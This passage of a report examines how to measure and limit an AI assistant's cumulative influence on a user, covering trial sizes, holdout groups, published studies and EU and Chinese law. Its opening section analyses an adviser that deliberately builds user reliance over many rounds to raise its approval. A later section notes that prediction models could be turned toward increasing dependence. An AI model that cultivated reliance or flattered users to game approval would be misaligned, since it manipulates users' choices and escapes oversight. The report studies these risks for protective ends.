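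In Oberman's example, a reliance-building answer immediately lowers the adviser's approval by 0.1. If the user starts with no reliance, the answer then adds 0.01 in every later round, with each round counting 5 percent less than the one before. Building reliance in the first round therefore adds about 0.097 over a 15-round session, which is less than the initial loss, and about 0.102 over a 16-round session, which is enough to make it worthwhile. If the session never ends, the adviser's best strategy is to build reliance for 64 rounds, until the user follows its advice about 47 percent of the time.

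If a developer checked before launch that no answer could influence the user by more than the user's current level of reliance, every answer would pass, even as that reliance grew. Oberman shows that a lasting cap on reliance works better, because it limits how much the adviser can reduce what the user could still achieve by her own choices. But the cap also restricts helpful influence, and it cannot undo what has already happened.

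The influence budget treats her trust as one of her reactions, so the bound holds however much she comes to rely on the assistant. However, it requires the assistant to stay extremely close to the baseline, whereas Oberman's cap would let the assistant write anything as long as she did not follow its advice too often. To enforce that cap, someone would have to know how often she followed the advice and what she would have done otherwise.

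Oberman also considers resetting the relationship at regular intervals. If sessions are short enough, the adviser has no incentive to build reliance, because each session ends before the gains from reliance can make up for the losses from building it. Oberman assumes that wiping the memory returns the user's reliance to its starting level, but the office worker would still be in the habit of asking the assistant after its memory was deleted.

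## Can total influence be measured in practice?

Nobody can enforce a limit on influence without measuring it. The log of the office worker's year contains all 7,300 questions and answers, and perhaps the message in which she mentions that she has resigned. Measuring the assistant's influence would require comparing that year with the one she would have had without it, which even a more detailed log could not show.

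Researchers can estimate what would have happened to a group under a different condition by assigning people to conditions at random. The groups should then be alike on average except for the effect of the condition, so one group's outcomes can stand in for what would have happened to the other. Other methods have a weaker substitute for this comparison, or none.

| Method | What researchers compare | What it can show | What it misses |
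|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly varying the response policy | People with different versions of the assistant | The effect of one version relative to another | Influence that all the versions share |
| Holdout group | People with a feature and people who go without it for months | The total effect of the feature | Effects on people who find the feature elsewhere |
| Switching conditions for one person | Her weeks with and without the assistant | Short-lived effects on her | Most effects that last |
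| Abstention | People who stop using AI and people who don't | The effect of stopping | Influence that survives the break |
| Donated histories | The same person's earlier and later messages | How her use changes | The baseline |
| Statistical models of logs | What follows different earlier messages | What predicts the next message | Causes outside the chat |

### Getting at the total

To compare how two response policies affect users over a year, a developer has to keep each user on the same policy throughout. If the policy were chosen at random for every answer, each user would get about half her answers from each policy. The test could then measure how an answer affects the user's next message, but not how a year of answers from one policy affects her.

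A holdout group is a small share of users who go without a feature, such as memory, that everyone else has. It can last a year, so it is probably the best way to measure a feature's cumulative influence. Withholding the whole assistant is harder because people could switch to a competitor's, and the comparison would then be with another model instead of with no assistant. The developer will probably also update the model during the year. Anderson and colleagues want providers to repeat the same well-being tests after every major update, which would show whether a new version agrees with users more readily, but a total for the year would still combine the influence of different versions.

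Switching one person between using and not using an assistant works for measuring effects that disappear quickly, such as a change in mood, but it can completely miss influence that lasts. Suppose the office worker uses the assistant every other week, and each week of use makes her permanently one percentage point surer that she is underpaid. After a year she is 26 points surer. But her certainty doesn't change during the weeks without the assistant, so she ends each of them as sure as she ended the week before, and comparing her certainty at the end of the two kinds of week would show no effect. Comparing how much it changed during each week would reveal the effect, unless her ordinary ups and downs hid a one-point change.

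Having people stop using AI has a similar weakness as a measure. When Zhao's participants gave up AI for two weeks, they kept whatever beliefs and habits they had picked up from it. If an assistant had permanently changed what someone thought about her job, she would think the same thing during a two-week break, and comparing the two periods would not reveal the change.

Donated chat histories can cover years, but they can't show why someone asks a chatbot to make more decisions than she used to. Statistical models such as Mehta's can estimate how strongly one message predicts another, but something outside the chat may affect both. Developers have an advantage because chatbots' answers are usually partly random. Two users who send the same message after the same history can get different answers by chance, and the developer can compare what they do next. This comparison measures the influence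 of single answers well, but adding up those effects still requires assumptions about how they fade and combine.

### How many people would a trial need?

Researchers comparing two groups of equal size need about 15.7/d² people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of d standard deviations. This assumes they accept a 5 percent chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 is the significance cut-off in standard errors and 0.84 is the extra margin that gives an 80 percent chance of passing it. Because d is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

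| Effect size d | People in each group | Payments for a one-year trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 390 | $1.6 million |
| 0.1 | about 1,570 | $6.5 million |
| 0.02 | about 39,000 | $160 million |

The last column is based on paying each participant $40 a week, as Zhao and colleagues did. It leaves out staff, software and dropouts. If a third of participants left during the year, the researchers would have to recruit 50% more people to finish with the planned number, and those who left might differ from those who stayed.

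By the same formula, a trial with 90 people in each group, such as Guingrich and Graziano's, can reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.42 or more. Measuring people before and after can make a trial much more sensitive. If the two scores correlate at 0.9, comparing how much people changed reduces the number needed to detect d = 0.1 from 1,570 to about 314 per group. This may help explain how Zhao and colleagues detected differences of that size with 625 people. But scores a year apart usually correlate less than scores two weeks apart, and at a correlation of 0.5 the advantage disappears.

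### What a provider could find out

A provider can run far larger tests. If OpenAI put 1 percent of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users into a test, it would have six million people in each group and could detect an effect size (d) of about 0.0016. That is a shift of about 0.03 percentage points in an estimate with a standard deviation of 20 points. Outside researchers could not afford such a trial, and they can't change how the deployed product answers or withhold its memory from a random group of users. They can build their own chatbot or pay people to stop using one, but those would be different experiments.

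Outcomes are hard for a provider to measure because it can see what people type and whether they keep subscribing, but rarely what happens to them afterwards. Anderson and colleagues propose following up days or weeks later with users who opt in, and using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale.

If 2 percent of the people in the large test answered such a questionnaire, each group would have 120,000 respondents, enough to detect a d of about 0.011. With numbers that large, who answers matters more than chance. If lonely people were slightly more likely to reply in one group than in the other, this alone could produce a difference of 0.01, and a larger sample would not remove it. The provider would also have an interest in the result, so outsiders would need access to the data and a say in the design. Li and colleagues call for independent researchers to have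 such access under set rules.

### Why one user's total stays uncertain

Even a perfect trial with millions of people would not show how much the assistant influenced the office worker. Suppose 5 percent of workers in the trial resign without the assistant and 6 percent resign with it. This could mean that the assistant led 1 percent of workers to resign and made no difference to the rest. But the results would be the same if it led 6 percent to resign who would have stayed, and persuaded the 5 percent who would have resigned to stay.

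If the office worker resigned while using the assistant, the chance that she would otherwise have stayed could therefore be anywhere from about 17 percent to 100 percent. Adding participants to the trial would not narrow this range. Knowing more about her, such as how unhappy she was in January, might narrow it, but the trial would then need to include enough people like her.

An experiment on her alone would take too long. Suppose each week with the assistant changes her confidence by one point, and her confidence normally varies by about two points from week to week. The effect size is then 0.5, and the formula calls for 63 weeks in each condition, or almost two and a half years in total. By then she might have a different job, and the assistant would probably run on a different model. She would also have to assume that a week with the assistant affects her as much in the second year as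 in the first.

### Testing whole histories

Researchers have made several proposals for detecting or limiting cumulative influence without measuring it exactly. Li and colleagues want evaluators to test a system on histories that vary in features such as the order in which a user reveals things, the pauses between sessions, or whether memory is on. The evaluators would check whether the system becomes more certain about something that remains unresolved, and whether it uses a fear the user mentioned in one context in advice about something else.

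Li and colleagues wrote a position paper and did not test these ideas on people or simulated users. Such tests would show how a system behaves over time. To study effects on people, they want researchers to ask whether users understood the purpose of the advice, considered real alternatives and felt able to decline, as well as whether they accepted it.

Anderson and colleagues, also in a position paper, suggest that an assistant could watch for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance or growing dependence on it for ordinary decisions. It could then describe the pattern to the user and ask whether she wants it to respond differently. This would show her some of the cumulative influence, but nobody has shown that it would change what she ends up believing or doing.

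### Choosing replies by their later effects

*Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (Picano and Niyato, 2026) proposes a chatbot that predicts how each reply will affect its relationship with the user. The paper divides that relationship into five stages, from using the chatbot as a tool to replacing human relationships with it. The chatbot estimates the stage from signs in the user's messages, such as whether she attributes feelings to the chatbot. It then chooses among five kinds of reply, from encouraging companionship to pointing her towards other people.

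Before sending a reply, the chatbot checks whether it could still choose later replies that keep the risk of reaching the last stage within the next eight turns below a limit, such as 5 percent. It repeats the check for three models of how the user might react. Of the replies that pass, it picks the one with the greatest combined weight of safe and useful continuations.

Picano and Niyato tested this on 600 simulated conversations of 30 turns each. When the chatbot always chose the kind of reply with the highest immediate usefulness score, which was encouraging companionship, 99.8 percent of simulated users reached the last stage. When it planned two replies ahead with a 5 percent limit, 2.7 percent did, but a simple filter that judged only the latest message did just as well. Planning helped much more when the protective replies were less effective. Then 2.7 percent reached the last stage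 with planning, compared with 17.8 percent with a filter that remembered the conversation but did not plan.

These results depend heavily on the simulated users. Almost all of them replaced human relationships within 30 turns if the chatbot kept encouraging companionship, which is far faster than anything in the trials of real users. Picano and Niyato based some of their numbers on real conversations, but they found no published estimate of how often neutral replies move users up a stage, so they chose that rate themselves. Their only test on real data checked whether models could recognise the signs of each stage in 177 messages from a public collection, and the labels used to score the models also came from language models. They say that the method still needs testing on real interactions over time.

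The safety limit also assumes that a user reacts like one of the three models. Even in the simulation, the planner's best estimate of the user's stage was wrong in 44 percent of turns.

### Notices to users

Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on real people in *SAFETY NUDGES*. Their browser extension sends each answer from ChatGPT or Claude to a second model (by default, one from a different company) to check it for problems such as overconfidence, flattery or invented facts. A small label under the answer then shows whether the second model found any.

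Forty-five frequent chatbot users had the extension for two weeks. It checked answers throughout but showed users the results only in the second week. It flagged about 43 percent of answers in the first week and 44 percent in the second. Afterwards, 44 of the 45 participants said it had made them more aware of potential harms.

The participants' messages changed much less. Participants asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the chatbot after 8.7 percent of the hidden flags and 10.8 percent of the visible ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. With 40 people in this comparison, the trial could reliably detect only fairly large changes, of about 0.44 standard deviations or more. It also had no control group, so anything else that changed between the two weeks could have affected the results.

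The labels may also have reassured people. Participants reported looking for other viewpoints less often in the second week, and some said they found unflagged answers easier to trust. That reassurance could be misplaced when the problem is cumulative. The extension checks no more than 12 recent messages from a conversation, so it could not detect that an assistant had mentioned pay in 80 of 100 answers over a year, and the office worker might see "No issues detected" under every one.

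### The cost in privacy

Measuring influence can require the records that people least want a company to keep. To find out how an assistant changed the office worker's view of her job, someone would need her questions about her manager, her salary and her health, and preferably information about her life outside the chat. Elangovan and colleagues stored their participants' conversations in a database, with consent, and sent them to a second AI provider for checking. Only 45 of the 134 people who met the study's requirements, which included agreeing to share chats, installed the extension and completed both weeks. People with more intimate conversations may have been less willing to take part, so the study would have little data on the users who most need protection.

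Measuring an average effect takes less data than measuring an individual one. A provider running a holdout test could store each user's group and a few survey answers without keeping any conversations. It could also use the user's own device to count how often the assistant mentions pay or the pension, and then delete the text. But with the text deleted, it could not check for a slant that nobody had thought to count.

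Monitoring individuals also produces many false alarms. Suppose one user in 1,000 is on a harmful trajectory, and a detector is right about 95 percent of those users and 95 percent of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 950 of the 1,000 on a harmful trajectory and 49,950 of the others, so about 98 percent of the flags would be wrong. If staff reviewed each flag, they would read the private conversations of almost 50,000 people who had been flagged by mistake.

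A model that predicts how someone will react can also be used to manipulate them. Picano and Niyato's chatbot uses its predictions to avoid making users dependent on it, but a company could use similar predictions to choose replies that increase dependence. Li and colleagues want every evaluation to include consent, limited data retention and secure access, and warn that a safeguard can create a new risk if it collects more information than it needs. Anderson and colleagues accept that long-term follow-up is noisy and raises privacy concerns, but reply that companies already optimise for engagement, which can have long-term effects on people's lives that nobody checks.

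### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if these distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2025 and covers distortion that is only an effect of the system, not just its objective. The Act's preamble mentions harms that may accumulate over time when it discusses systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. But a series of accurate answers that nobody designed to manipulate would probably not count as a banned technique. The ban also requires that the person made a decision she would not otherwise have made. A regulator would struggle to prove this about one user, because nobody can observe what she would have decided without the system.

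The EU's Digital Services Act imposes a broader duty to look for harm. Online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large must assess systemic risks at least once a year, including serious harm to mental well-being. They must also give approved researchers access to data for studying those risks. These duties apply to a chatbot only if it qualifies as a platform or search engine. Even then, access to existing data would not give researchers a randomised control group.

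China's more specific rules for human-like AI services came into force on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). The law firm City-Yuwa provides the full text in Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Providers may not pander to users so much that they cause emotional dependence and damage real relationships, or psychologically manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. They also may not make replacing human contact or creating dependence a goal of the service.

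When a provider notices signs of excessive dependence, it must remind the user that the content comes from an AI. It must also remind users about the time after every two hours of continuous use. Someone who asks 20 short questions over a day would never see the time reminder, however much the answers influenced her.

The Chinese rules also show how monitoring can conflict with privacy. Providers have to recognise when a user is dependent, which may require looking at the user's history. But users can delete their chat records, and providers need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal conversations, unless another law provides otherwise.

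Services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users must carry out a safety assessment. It covers matters such as users' ages, how long they use the service and how the provider handles emergencies, but it need not include a comparison with a baseline. Where no other law sets the penalty, regulators can order a provider to stop the service and fine it up to 200,000 yuan, or roughly $30,000. The payments for the smallest trial in the table above would total about 50 times that maximum fine.

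The rules apply only to services that offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude work assistants and question-answering services that don't offer this, so they probably wouldn't cover most of what the office worker uses her assistant for.
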